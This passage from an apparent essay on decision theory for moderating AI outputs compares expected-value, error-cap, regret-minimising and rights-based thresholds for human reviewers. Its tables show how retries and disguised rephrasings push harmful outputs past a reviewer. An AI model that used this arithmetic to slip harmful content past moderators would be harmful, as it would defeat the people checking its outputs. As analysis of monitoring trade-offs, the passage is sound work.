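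A cost ratio worked out for single items also leaves out retries. A reviewer who catches 71% of harmful outputs misses 29%. If a user can rephrase and try again up to three times after being caught, the chance of getting a harmful output past the reviewer rises to about 75%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the first flag leads to a ban that works, the chance stays at 29%. The value of flagging an item therefore depends on what the company does after the flag.

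The expected-value standard works least well for rare catastrophes. Suppose 1 output in a million would help someone cause a disaster, and the reviewer's d′ is 2.

| Assumed k | Catastrophic outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 84% | 16% |
| 10 million | 98% | 56% |

Nobody can estimate the harm from an unprecedented disaster to within a factor of ten, and each factor of ten completely changes the flagging policy. The prevalence of harmful outputs is just as uncertain and affects the policy just as much.

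Critics sometimes add that averages are irrelevant to an event that may happen only once. Winterfeldt and Edwards call this an "antique fallacy" because anyone who adopts a strategy will apply it repeatedly, even if the circumstances differ each time. That is a good answer for ordinary errors, but it is less convincing for a loss so large that there would be no later decisions to make up for it. A company facing such a loss might reasonably prefer a rule that does not depend on k.

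### What other standards would require

Several such rules exist, and they lead to very different thresholds. The table applies them to the shared example, with 2% of items harmful and a d′ of 2. The last two columns show the cost ratio and probability threshold each rule implies.

| Standard | c | Misses | False alarms | Implied k | Flags above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, k = 20 | 0.45 | 29% | 7% | 20 | 4.8% |
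| Keep false alarms to 1% | 1.33 | 63% | 1% | 3.5 | 22% |
| Keep misses to 10% | −0.28 | 10% | 24% | 86 | 1.1% |
| Minimise the worst regret, k between 5 and 100 | 0.12 | 19% | 13% | 39 | 2.5% |
| Flag only what is probably harmful | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% | 1 | 50% |
| Stop all of ten versions, 95% of the time | −1.57 | 0.5% | 71% | 1,130 | 0.09% |

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed limiting the rate of one kind of error and then making the other as rare as possible. The rule is attractive when people dispute both how common harmful outputs are and how much worse one kind of error is than the other, because it requires neither figure. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a limit on false alarms does not determine how many misses are tolerable.

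Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, defends caps on critical errors for software that reads invoices and bank statements. An average score can hide a few disastrous errors, such as a lost minus sign, among thousands of correct letters, but under a cap, correct letters cannot offset critical errors. Lonkar also points out that finding no errors in a test does not prove that there are none. For an employer to be 95% confident that a reviewer misses no more than 10% of harmful outputs, the reviewer would need to catch all of at least 29 harmful test items.

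**Minimising regret.** Regret is the extra loss from using a threshold instead of the best one for the true k. Suppose people agree only that k is between 5 and 100. If the company assumes k is 5 and it is actually 100, its regret is about 7,000 units. If it assumes k is 100 and it is actually 5, its regret is about 1,900 units. Setting the threshold at c = 0.12 limits the regret to about 770 units in either case.

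This is a sensible way to settle a dispute between two reasonable camps, but it gives too much influence to whoever proposes the most extreme figure. If one participant insisted that k might be 1,000, the rule would raise false alarms from 13% to 42%.

**Rights and legal duties.** Someone who believes in a right not to be wrongly accused may hold that no sum of benefits to other people can outweigh it. A right never to be wrongly flagged would forbid all flagging, because the curves for harmless and harmful items overlap. A workable right must instead guarantee some standard of evidence or a fair procedure, such as an appeal. The table uses the civil courts' standard, which requires that an accusation be more likely true than false. At that standard, the reviewer misses 83% of the harmful items.

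A right of this kind protects each item's author, while the 1% cap only limits how many harmless items get flagged overall. Under the cap, the reviewer can still flag an item that has only a 22% chance of being harmful.

Legal duties can work in the other direction, by requiring a company to report a certain kind of material once it is aware of it. Reviewers should not then weigh the benefits of each report, but they still need a threshold for how sure they must be that an item is of that kind.

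Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, ask what a moderator can achieve however the audience responds. In their model, a sender posts a message, the moderator can block, label or alter it, and a receiver then decides how to act. Using results by the statistician David Blackwell, they conclude that the moderator can be certain of changing the outcome only by removing information, meaning that the receiver can no longer reconstruct what the original message would have told them.

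A reader who never gets bomb-making instructions, for example, cannot build the bomb, however determined they are. But when a moderator blocks or labels a claim about vaccine safety that contains no real information, the receiver still has everything they need to act as before, and may do so if they distrust the moderator.

No threshold for flagging the vaccine claim is robust, then. Whether there is a robust threshold for the bomb instructions depends on whether the sender can adapt. Kominers and Shapiro show that if the sender can, the moderator must also remove the information from every other message that could carry it, including disguised ones. Assuming independent errors, if ten versions reach a reviewer who catches each with 71% probability, at least one gets through 97% of the time. To stop all ten with 95% confidence, the reviewer would have to flag 71% of harmless outputs as well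 (last row of the table). If the sender had unlimited attempts, the reviewer would have to block every output.

Kominers and Shapiro note that if the knowledge used to make bombs also helps people make fertiliser, a policy that prevents every bomb must also prevent some useful fertiliser. Their criterion is deliberately demanding, because it does not count measures that work on most people but not everyone. A warning label that a determined sceptic ignores may still stop many casual readers from sharing a false claim, and a company could reasonably value that.

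### The defence that every threshold implies a cost ratio

Supporters of expected value can point to the "implied k" column. A team that refuses to compare harms and caps false alarms at 1% is still passing up chances to catch one more harmful output in exchange for about 3.5 more false alarms. On this view, the team has an implicit cost ratio and would be more honest to state it. Winterfeldt and Edwards similarly hold that any instruction to experiment participants that specifies a trade-off is equivalent to a set of costs and payoffs.

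The argument works only for one queue at one time, because the same cap implies different ratios for different queues. If 10% of items were harmful instead of 2%, the 1% cap would imply a k of 0.6, and if 0.2% were harmful, it would imply a k of 35. The team is committed to the cap and has no single hidden view about how bad a miss is. The same is true of a reviewer who fails the signal-strength test.

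A supporter of expected value may answer that such inconsistency is itself a fault. Suppose the company has reviewers with a d′ of 2 and two queues of 10,000 items each. In one queue, 10% of the items are harmful, and in the other, 0.2% are.

| Rule in both queues | Total misses | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms capped at 1% | 640 | 190 |
| k = 1 | 560 | 160 |

Using one ratio throughout gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so the cap has no benefit if all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad.

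But the improvement comes from treating the two groups of users differently. Harmless users in the first queue now face a 1.8% chance of a false alarm, up from 1%, while those in the second face almost none. Reviewers also catch almost nothing in the second queue. Someone who wants every harmless user to have the same protection can consistently reject this exchange, because they care about who bears the errors, not only how many there are. An inconsistent k is a mistake only for people who accept that errors can be added up across users. The two sides' real disagreement is over whether to accept this, which data on reviewers' decisions cannot settle.

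The inference is also weakened because expected value changes little near its maximum (a "flat maximum"), so a reviewer whose k is 20 loses little by acting as if it were 10. An implied k of 10 is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer consciously thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and it does not justify a manager accusing them of caring too little about harm.

A more modest version of the defence is stronger. Any threshold on a given queue trades missed harmful outputs against false flags at some rate, which a company can estimate and publish. That rate describes the policy's effects, so it does not depend on reviewers' beliefs, anyone's motives, or whether the policy is consistent elsewhere. People who reject expected value can also use it, for instance to see how much more harm is missed when a policy respects a right or a cap.

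Stating the figures also lets outsiders find mistakes. Bachar and colleagues print the cost formula that their system minimises. It adds the full price of an error that slips through, but when a reviewer catches an error, it adds the price of the review and subtracts the price of the error. This counts the saving from catching an error twice. With accurate probabilities and the stated prices, the company should pay for a human check when the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Minimising the printed formula would lower that threshold to 32%. Bachar and colleagues report that changing the ratio does not affect the ranking of the methods they compare, so their main comparison may well stand, but a company that copied the formula would pay for far more reviews than its prices justify.
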